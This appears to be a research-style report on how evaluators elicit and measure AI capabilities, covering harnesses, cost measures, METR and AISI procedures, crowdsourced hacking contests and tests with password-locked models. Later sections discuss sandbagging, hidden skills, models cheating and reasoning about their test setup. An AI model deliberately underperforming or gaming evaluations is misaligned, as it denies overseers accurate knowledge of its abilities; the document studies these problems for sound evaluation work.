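OpenAI's post-training, which included teaching the model to follow instructions, added about 26 points before rounding. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness had a similar effect, so this post-training was equivalent to about one model generation. METR's own work added 8 points, or roughly a third of a generation.

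That last gain was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anything from zero to about 16 points, or 0.6 of a generation. It is also the only gain that came from better elicitation of a fixed model, because OpenAI's post-training changed GPT-4's weights. More software didn't always help, since two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness.

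METR gives several reasons to distrust the exact figures. It chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents and dropped some task families on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the model from before post-training, so that model's score of 5% is probably too low. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, left many obvious techniques untried, and didn't focus on dangerous tasks, where developers may have left more room for improvement. It also designed its techniques mostly for GPT-4. Equal effort on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap between the two models, and a given gain from elicitation would then have equaled a larger share of that gap.

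METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once a developer has competently trained the model for agentic work. Software engineering soon provided a counterexample. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses increased success on the benchmark SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with a simple harness. New models in the simple harness didn't match the previous generation's best agent, so a good harness improved results on SWE-bench more than a new generation of models did.

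That advantage has since shrunk, although AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two specialised coding harnesses, using the time horizon as the common unit. Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's own harness in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Later the same year, another harness made a very large difference to Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so the value of a harness, measured in model generations, varies with the tasks.

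### Models already trained to reason

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, but developers now train models to use it unprompted. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from this change. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, then found the point on the curve that matched each reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the reasoning model o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a GPT-4o trained with about nine times more compute. Across all the models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

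Results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, suggest that extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the two gains multiply to 10, each is a factor of about 3. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

The scale is much harder to use for a new prompt or harness on a current reasoning model. Suppose a model scores 50% with 10,000 tokens of thinking and 60% with 100,000. Its baseline score p depends on the token budget, so the CEG does too. An evaluator who lets the new prompt use more tokens will credit the prompt with gains that came from longer thinking. Using the same token budget in steps 1 and 2 prevents this error.

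Step 3 remains difficult because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and there may not be enough text in the world to train a model with C′ operations. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out a more basic weakness. Training compute used to be a good proxy for the resources a capability required, but it is a worse one now that users can also improve capability by running a model for longer.

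The Wharton tests found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought little or no benefit. The scale can still express this result, as a CEG near 1. The 2023 estimate of more than 9 therefore no longer applies to such models.

### Dollars per solved task

Longer thinking and larger models both cost money, so their gains can be compared by cost. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures models by the expected cost of a correct answer, much as Irregular measures cost per success on hacking tasks.

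Suppose an attempt at a yes-or-no question costs $0.10 and is right 60% of the time. A correct answer then costs $0.10/0.6, or about $0.17, on average. Taking the majority of three independent attempts raises accuracy to 64.8% but triples the cost, so a correct answer costs about $0.46. Erol and colleagues tested real models and likewise found that majority voting didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six benchmarks. Having a model revise its own work lowered the cost on two, by 7% and 25%. Having a model estimate how many tokens it needed, then keep to that budget, lowered the cost by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

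Majority voting can therefore have a CEG above 1 and still waste money. The dollar figure is usually more useful to a business, but as with the hacking tasks, it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know how well the model can perform with the best prompting.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses by the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models under several harnesses. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to one designed for the benchmark cut this cost by a factor of about 100. After controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. These gains depend on which general harness is the baseline, and a weaker one would have made them look larger. Some of the specialised harnesses may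 also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. On GAIA, the specialised harness raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a single cost ratio can't describe its effect across models.

METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon for open-ended work, which cost per solved task doesn't suit because an agent can keep improving its result. This is the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000 for the agents it tested.

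The expenditure horizon can miss gains from elicitation. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then gets stuck. Its horizon is $2,500, which is what people would spend to make the same progress. A better harness that let the agent find the same improvement for $250 would leave the horizon unchanged, while one that let it find a 2% improvement would raise the horizon to $5,000.

### Months of progress

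Policymakers may find it easiest to think of a gain as the time developers would take to achieve it with new models. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. A prompt that raises a score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with α = 2 adds 0.20 units, equivalent to about 4.4 months of progress. If α is 1, the same ten-point gain is equivalent to 8.8 months.

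This conversion treats capability as a single number, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. A prompt that helps on one benchmark is even less likely to improve results on all the others by the same number of months.

The equivalent period also depends on which trend the evaluator uses. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues equate their 100-fold saving to roughly two years, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one mathematics benchmark and every 7.1 months on another. At those rates, a 100-fold saving would be equivalent to 17 or 47 months.

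Converting a CEG into months is even less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. The other two estimates imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months, but the 7½-month figure is based on the falling price of running models, not on training compute. MIRI puts the halving time for training compute at about 2 months, or a 60-fold reduction per year. Depending on the estimate used, a CEG of 10 would represent 7 to 27 months of progress in methods.

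The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, so a month of progress on those tasks is now a larger improvement than it was a few years ago. Reports of a gain in months should therefore include the raw scores and the trend used to convert them.

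## How much elicitation effort is enough?

All the conversions in the previous section start from a measured gain, whose size depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked. An evaluator might always find a better setup with more work, so they need a reason to stop other than having found the best one.

### METR's procedure for handling failures

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines aim to estimate the score a model could reach with moderate extra work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, giving the model suitable tools, a command line, room to reason before it acts, and some way to manage tasks too long for its input. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning, which an evaluator of a fixed model has to leave out. The model shouldn't be noticeably worse than its predecessors at simple tasks such as following instructions and using tools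 in the right format.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures into three types.

| Type | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug in the harness cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
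| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without fitting these tasks too closely | Leave it, unless the evaluator has already chosen to treat this type as spurious |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. One common cause is a token limit that is too low. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt with output limits of 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. Eight produced invalid output at the lower limit, and all 11 produced valid output at the higher one. Trade-offs also have easy fixes, but a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, telling a model to check its work less would save tokens on long tasks but cause mistakes on delicate ones.

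Consistent errors are more likely to be spurious. For example, if a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a line in the prompt may correct it. METR counts the failure as real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need.

The evaluator keeps fixing and rerunning until no spurious failures remain on the development set. For the other types of failure, work can stop once the evaluator has addressed every major cause, or has addressed the five biggest and found that new ones keep appearing. After the test run, the evaluator writes down why each unsuccessful run failed and states that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. An outside reviewer can check the explanations against the transcripts.

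Counting spurious failures as successes can make a score too high. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 test tasks and refuses to attempt 10. Counting the refusals as successes gives 60%. If the model would have passed those 10 at the same rate as the other 90, its real score is about 56%. Rerunning the tasks after a general fix is safer, because the result is still a lower bound.

The limit of five causes also depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. An evaluator who lists "chose the wrong tool", "gave it the wrong input" and "ignored its output" as separate causes will reach five sooner than one who calls all three "poor tool use". METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the three types behave as it expected.

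### What METR does now

METR's account of its time-horizon measurements, last updated in May 2026, describes much the same procedure as in 2024. Staff choose a harness on a small development set, make changes to address spurious failures, and then move to a larger, separate test set. The account mentions neither fine-tuning nor the limit of five causes. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but broken tasks and infrastructure usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

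When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 8 million tokens per run, the results had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The estimated time horizon barely changed. In the same study, staff examined tasks where the specialised harnesses did much worse than METR's own, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks.

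Some large uncertainties remain even with better elicitation. METR (2026) had OpenAI's own guide to setting up the Codex harness when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon still varied from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

METR's guidelines are mainly about which failures to fix. The AI Security Institute's protocol, published in July 2025, treats elicitation as an experiment and asks whether a technique really improved the score. It is a checklist with four main requirements:

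- **A baseline.** Researchers need a score without the new technique to compare with. A weak baseline exaggerates the gain, as happened with the deliberately bad seed prompts described earlier.
- **A pilot study.** A small trial can expose broken tools before the expensive runs begin. It also shows how much scores vary, and so how many tasks the full experiment needs.
- **A specific type of analysis.** If researchers choose it before seeing the results, they can't pick whichever comparison happens to favour the technique.
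- **Negative results.** Researchers report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Those records also let a reader see how many setups lie behind the winning score.

The Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its advice on the craft, such as how to write a good prompt, as still developing.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistering the work. Evaluators would write, review and approve an experiment plan and a draft report before they start setting up the model. The Network also suggests using two to five tasks for informal exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 tasks, this could leave only 20 for the test, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and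 an evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune on a smaller share of them.

### Recording effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the tokens, dollars and time they used, state what these figures include, and explain any difference from the resources they planned to use.

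Evaluators need several measures of elicitation effort because each one can mislead. Counting prompts gives a changed comma the same weight as a week's redesign. Staff hours don't show whether the staff knew the subject. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and *BRQGen* (2026) warns that token counts from different models therefore aren't directly comparable.

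Models given the same time limit can do very different amounts of work. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) gave four models 600 seconds each to look for faults in text-based programs. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 150,000 tokens over 53 calls, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 24,000 over 13. The models' apparent performance depended mainly on how many steps they completed before time ran out.

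Spending is easier to compare, but prices change and an average can hide large differences. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of less than $2 each. Yet Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* found that the cost of running one agent through one benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude.

A short table can hold the essentials. This one describes an invented evaluation of how well two models find security flaws in software.

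| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Setups tried | 24 | 6 |
| Staff hours | 80 | 15 |
| Specialist knowledge | Security engineer for 20 hours | None |
| Development tasks | 50 | 50 |
| Token limit per attempt | 5 million | 5 million |
| Tokens used in the search | 2.4 billion | 600 million |
| Cost of those tokens | $2,400 | $600 |
| Best development score after 6 setups | 50% | 52% |
| Best development score at the end | 58% | 52% |
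| Score on 200 test tasks | 54% | 50% |

The two rows of development scores show whether the search was still improving results when it stopped. Trying more than six setups clearly helped with model A. We don't know whether it would have helped with model B.

### Unequal effort on two models

The evaluation in that table gives no good reason to prefer either model. Model A's test score is slightly higher, but A had four times as many setups as model B and a specialist's help. After six setups each, B was 2 points ahead, though a difference that small means little with 50 development tasks. The evaluator could extend the search on B, or also test the best of A's first six setups and report both comparisons.

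The bias can favour either model, depending on what the evaluator wants to show. A company advertising a new model has a reason to put the most elicitation effort into that model. If the company wants to argue that the new model is no more dangerous than one already on sale, it benefits from putting more effort into the old one.

Giving each model the same number of hours doesn't fully solve the problem, because people have had longer to learn what works with an older model. The best harness also differs between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simple harness ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore says that evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but may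 need to prompt each model differently to find out what it can do.

### Matching effort to the user

The budget for the prompted ceiling should match the user the evaluator is worried about. For a casual user, a few plainly worded prompts in the ordinary product may be enough. A skilled amateur can download a good public harness and spend some weekends adapting it. A funded team can hire specialists, build its own harness and pay for very long runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* similarly argues that scores at small token budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources, while scores at large budgets are informative about misuse by well-resourced groups.

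Some developers have adopted this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the relevant threat actors. The review gave the company 75% on this criterion and recommended more detail on the resources it assumed those actors would have. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether the company kept its commitment.

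Many casual users together can also search more thoroughly than any one of them. Suppose one prompt in a thousand gets a model to complete a dangerous task. A person who tries ten prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. If 10,000 people each try ten, about 100 of them will succeed. Evaluators of a widely available model should therefore consider the combined effort of its users, even if no single user is especially skilled.

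### When to stop

An evaluator has to decide when to stop looking for better setups, how many tokens to allow per attempt, and how many times to repeat the attempts.

Looking for better setups often brings diminishing returns. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested increasingly sophisticated prompts on four models. Accuracy, corrected for chance, rose from 37% to 42% after the first revision and then stayed at about that level. Even that rise wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Such a plateau would be a good reason to stop revising that prompt, though a different approach might still work.

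It seems best to set the stopping rule in advance and base it on the resources of the user of concern. If that user has 40 hours and $1,000, the evaluator can stop after spending that much and report whether the score was still rising. Stopping earlier is reasonable if several quite different methods have each raised the score by less than the measurement error.

AISI's proposed minimum informative budget for tokens is the point at which a model's reach stops growing. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks in at least two of five attempts with 1 million tokens, 42 with 5 million, 47 with 10 million, and 48 with either 20 or 40 million. A limit of 10 million would miss one task within the model's reach, and a limit of 1 million would miss 18. The evaluator needs some runs at a large budget to find where the growth stops.

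Evaluators can save the most on repeated attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that monitors how precise the results are during an evaluation. It calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, for each task and for the model's score over a group of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned length.

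The accompanying paper, Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on an evaluation with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. Out of 2,000 trials, that would leave between 60 and 860. Sixty trials would leave most of the 200 tasks untried, so a cut that large suits an evaluator who needs an average score but not one who wants to know which tasks the model can solve.

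The main danger of stopping early is missing rare successes. If a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, 60 attempts will all fail 74% of the time. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Simpler rules lack this protection. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to a feature of its evaluation software, suggests skipping the remaining attempts at a task after consistent results. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task, an evaluator who gave up after three failures would abandon the task 73% of the time.

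AISI recommends trying optstop on finished evaluations first, then running it in the background of a full evaluation, and only then letting it stop evaluations early. The tasks must run in random order, or the early results may come mostly from easy ones. AISI tested optstop on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and expects smaller percentage savings in evaluations with few planned trials, which are common in expensive agent testing. Optstop doesn't check the quality of the setup, so with a poor prompt it will stop at a precise estimate of a score that is too low.

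A different rule is better for comparing models. If an evaluator checks for a significant difference at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches, two equally good models will appear to differ about 14% of the time. Sequential tests use stricter thresholds to account for repeated checks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues propose such tests in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, with stopping rules for different purposes, such as ranking models or choosing one. The evaluator can then stop after a few tasks if the difference between models is large, and otherwise run more.

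### Inviting others to beat the score

It is hard for evaluators to verify on their own that no easy improvement remains. METR suggests having another team try to improve the score substantially, and outsiders have often managed it. The gains from Naptime, described earlier, are one example. In another, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research spent five weeks on the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF and reached 92% with GPT-4o, while earlier published results had reached 40%. A newer model may explain part of that rise, because the benchmark's original paper dates from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions reports of third parties using harnesses to reveal greater hacking capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

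Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two contests in which Palisade invited outsiders to elicit these capabilities. The first, in March 2025, offered $7,500 in prizes and set 20 hacking challenges for AI agents and human teams. Palisade chose the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, while three outside agents each solved 19, and the best of them placed 20th among 403 registered teams.

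An evaluator who relied on React&Plan would have reported 70% instead of 95%. But Palisade could have discovered this without a contest, because its second entry, the commercial product Claude Code with a prompt for hacking, also solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

Hours of work also predicted the entries' results poorly. The makers of one outside agent, CAI, had spent about 500 hours on its harness. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, with prompts that told the model to inspect each task carefully and not to guess the answer. Both entries solved 19 challenges. The contest couldn't show how much CAI's additional hours had helped, because so many agents scored close to the maximum.

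The second contest had 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. CAI solved 20 and Palisade's best agent solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's harness wasn't designed to do. Outsiders are useful partly because they are unlikely to share all of an evaluator's oversights. The 17-hour entrant didn't take part, so this contest doesn't show how much the extra hours mattered either.

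Contests cost more than the prize money. At $100 an hour, the work on CAI alone was worth $50,000, although its makers can reuse the harness. Turnout is also unpredictable. Palisade invited nine security startups to the first contest and none accepted, although one it hadn't invited asked to join. Only one outside team entered the second. An unbeaten evaluator's score is reassuring only if capable teams made a serious attempt to beat it.

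A score that holds up under such attempts may still become outdated. AISI lists new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to retest a model, even when it hasn't changed.

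## How can an evaluator tell that a score is too low or too high?

A score may still be too low even after outsiders have tried and failed to beat it, because they may all have missed the same approach. For an ordinary model, nobody knows how far the score falls below what the model can do. Researchers can measure this gap for a model they have trained to hide a skill, so such models are useful for testing elicitation methods.

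### Models with a known hidden skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. For the coding version, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give strong answers to problems with the password and to copy the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, on problems without it. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

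A simple measure of success is the share of the hidden gap that a method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues focused on fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 solutions was not much better than training on 4. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

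The quality of the solutions mattered a lot. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but did worse than they did with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the hidden performance without good solutions, if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

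*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights, including prompting and activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it runs. It tested two kinds of locked model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses both. The simpler kind learns to answer correctly with the password and incorrectly without it. The "circuit-broken" kind gets further training that makes its internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. This is supposed to make the hidden skill harder to recover.

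On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who tried these methods only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted prompting too much.

A later paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), suggests why steering failed. It found that a password-locked model's accuracy stays at the locked level until one component of the model's internal activity gets close to that component's value in an honest model, so a small change in the right direction has no effect. Setting the component to the honest value recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy in eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. (Above 100%, the model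 slightly beat its honest score.) An evaluator who tries steering and sees no change therefore learns little about what the model can do.

### From planted skills to natural ones

All these test models underperform by design. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Josh Clymer, 2025) warns that a model that learned to underperform in ordinary training might do so by a different mechanism. Le and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, because the component they had to change depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had induced the underperformance. The subject mattered much less, since a setting fitted on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous topics. A method that works on internal activity may therefore need adjusting for each mechanism, and when underperformance arises naturally, nobody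 knows the mechanism in advance.

Testing a method on several kinds of planted model reduces this worry. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) built a more demanding set of five, including two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated weaker models. The researchers also trained unrelated odd behaviours into both the underperforming models and the honest ones, so that an auditor couldn't tell them apart just by noticing signs of fine-tuning.

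When researchers plant a skill in a password-locked model, they know the score the model gets with the password, so they can check whether an elicitation method reaches that score. This test doesn't show whether the method would find a skill that no one has ever seen the model use.

Most of the low scores described in earlier sections had causes other than a lock. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games because the harness discarded its reasoning, and a method that removes locks wouldn't have fixed the harness. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their experiments leave out gains from tools, harnesses and large amounts of further training. High recovery on a password-locked model is good evidence that a method can remove a simple learned block, but not that the evaluator has found the best setup.

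### When does prompting bound what a model can do?

Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability. Clymer instead sets out what an evaluator would have to show to claim one, but only for a fixed model in a fixed environment.

For misuse by people, Clymer's test is whether the evaluator's team is at least as capable as the users it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than the likely number of lone terrorists. They don't have more than the whole open-source community, but they can use whatever it publishes.

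It is harder to rule out that the model itself will do better in real use than it did in the test. One possible reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on an evaluation. Clymer considers prompting a "helpful-only" model, one that the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing, and gives three premises for treating its score as a bound:

1. The evaluator has listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform. Clymer's examples are underperforming on purpose to appear safe, an aversion to harmful tasks, and imitating what a human would write instead of working out the best answer.
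2. Helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours, because they would also have shown up during that training.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

An evaluator can never be completely sure of the first premise, because the list may be missing unknown causes. In practice, the list also needs to include faults outside the model, such as a broken tool.

The second is plausible for refusals. A model that refuses harmful requests will refuse on many tasks, so a developer who includes some harmful tasks in training will see the refusals and can train them away. It is less plausible for human imitation, because a model could follow every instruction helpfully and still use methods suited to a person. Clymer notes that in one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

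Deliberate underperformance matters for the third premise. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence against it: the model can't reason its way to such a strategy, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. The first kind looked strong when Clymer wrote, because models could barely do this reasoning, but it is weaker now. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reasoning about the test environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. The trend is also weak evidence when a skill has always improved unpredictably.

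Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. This was reasonable support at the time, but a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence if models can act without writing down why. AISI has since found models cheating without doing so, as described below.

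The argument therefore works best for weak models and for skills that nobody, including the model, has a reason to hide. When the third premise is in doubt, Clymer recommends fine-tuning on the particular task.

### Fine-tuning as a check

Although fine-tuning can't measure the prompted ceiling, it can warn an evaluator that a prompted score is too low. A sensible check has four steps:

1. Divide the tasks into a training set and a test set, and record the model's prompted score on the test set.
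2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a few good solutions from the training set.
3. Score the copy on the test set with the same prompt.
4. Do the same with a comparable model that probably isn't underperforming, to see how much the training teaches.

Suppose four examples raise the first model's score from 40% to 70%, but raise the comparison model's score only from 40% to 45%. Four examples contain too little information to teach a difficult skill, and the comparison suggests that learning from them accounts for only about 5 points of the first model's gain. The other 25 points probably reflect ability the model already had, so the evaluator should look for a prompt or harness that brings it out.

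If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, the result is reassuring only under certain conditions. Clymer's argument has three premises here too.

**The training tasks cover whatever the model underperforms on.** This is likely if the evaluator draws the training and test tasks at random from one large population. But dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks. If an evaluator randomly splits ten tasks into two sets of five, and the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and training doesn't cover it. Similar problems arise when the evaluator deliberately makes the sets different, for instance to avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill.

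**The training needs to reward better performance than the model is showing.** Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama 7B and on code critiques show what happens when it doesn't. In the code critique task, models had to explain why a program was wrong, and training on reference explanations left the locked models well short of their score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning had made the original skill better than the reference explanations could teach. The same would happen with a model that is better than the people writing its solutions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions, but it does need a reliable way to mark answers, and it can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that does so once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of producing none in 1,000.

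**The training removes the underperformance it penalises.** Planted skills provide good evidence for this, since a handful of solutions often sufficed. Clymer argues that natural cases should also take few examples, because "don't underperform" is a simple change. But rare underperformance hardly affects the training loss, so training may not remove it. Training may also fail to elicit some skills, such as learning over a month of work, if developers can train only on much shorter tasks. Clymer also considers models that actively resist training, but thinks this would take very advanced abilities.

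The second premise seems the most likely to fail as models improve. Software can mark answers in mathematics and programming, so an evaluator can keep training a model past human level. But people have to write the solutions or mark the answers for judgements such as which research project to pursue, so a model's low score might partly reflect those people's limits.

### Reading the transcripts

Many causes of a low score are easier to find by reading what the model did. A team at AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from tests in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. AISI identified the models only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with the letter standing for the developer. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

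The team first read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for anything that suggested a fault. It then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, and finally searched some of them for particular phrases and had another language model label the messages. It found several faults that the success rates had concealed:

| Fault | What the transcripts contained |
|---|---|
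| Refusing | In about 30% of B4's attempts, nearly all the model's messages were refusals |
| Triggering the developer's safeguards | 31% of B5's transcripts contained a usage-policy warning |
| Giving up | On unsolved tasks, 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do |
| Not using the tools | Fewer than 75% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call |
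| Not reasoning | A3 and A4 barely used their reasoning mode, although it was set to "high" |

B4 often submitted its refusals through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. An evaluator who checked only whether the model was using its tools might have thought it was working hard on the tasks.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, the chance that it would refuse all ten attempts at a given task would be 0.3¹⁰, or less than one in 100,000, and the share of tasks solved at least once might have changed little. If it always refused the same tasks, it made no real attempt at 30% of them. The second case seems closer to the truth, at least for hard tasks, because in a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used its command line or Python on seven. AISI didn't rerun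 the tests with the faults fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 could have solved.

The methods also disagreed about B5, which shows why one method isn't enough. The phrase search found many policy warnings in B5's transcripts, but the language model labelled almost none of B5's messages as refusals. The model labelled messages one at a time from a smaller sample, and more than three quarters of B5's messages contained no commentary to label.

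Labelling 90 failed transcripts for ten kinds of statement cost about £300. At that rate, labelling all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000, though shorter transcripts would have lowered the total. AISI recommends that evaluators actively look for evidence that their results are wrong and publish the results of these checks with the scores.

Evaluators can also use transcripts to find inflated scores. AISI looked for runs marked as successful in which the model had written only one message, which would have meant a lucky guess or broken marking, and found none.

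### Memorised answers and leaked hints

If a model may have memorised a test's answers but no long verbatim quotation reveals this, an evaluator can write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 published tasks and 60 of 100 new ones. The difference has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or 6.3 points, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new tasks might be harder. To check, the evaluator can use a model trained before the old tasks were published as a control, since it should do equally well on both sets if they are equally hard.

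Keeping tasks private helps only if running a model on them doesn't expose them. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it therefore looks for hosting companies that retain no data.

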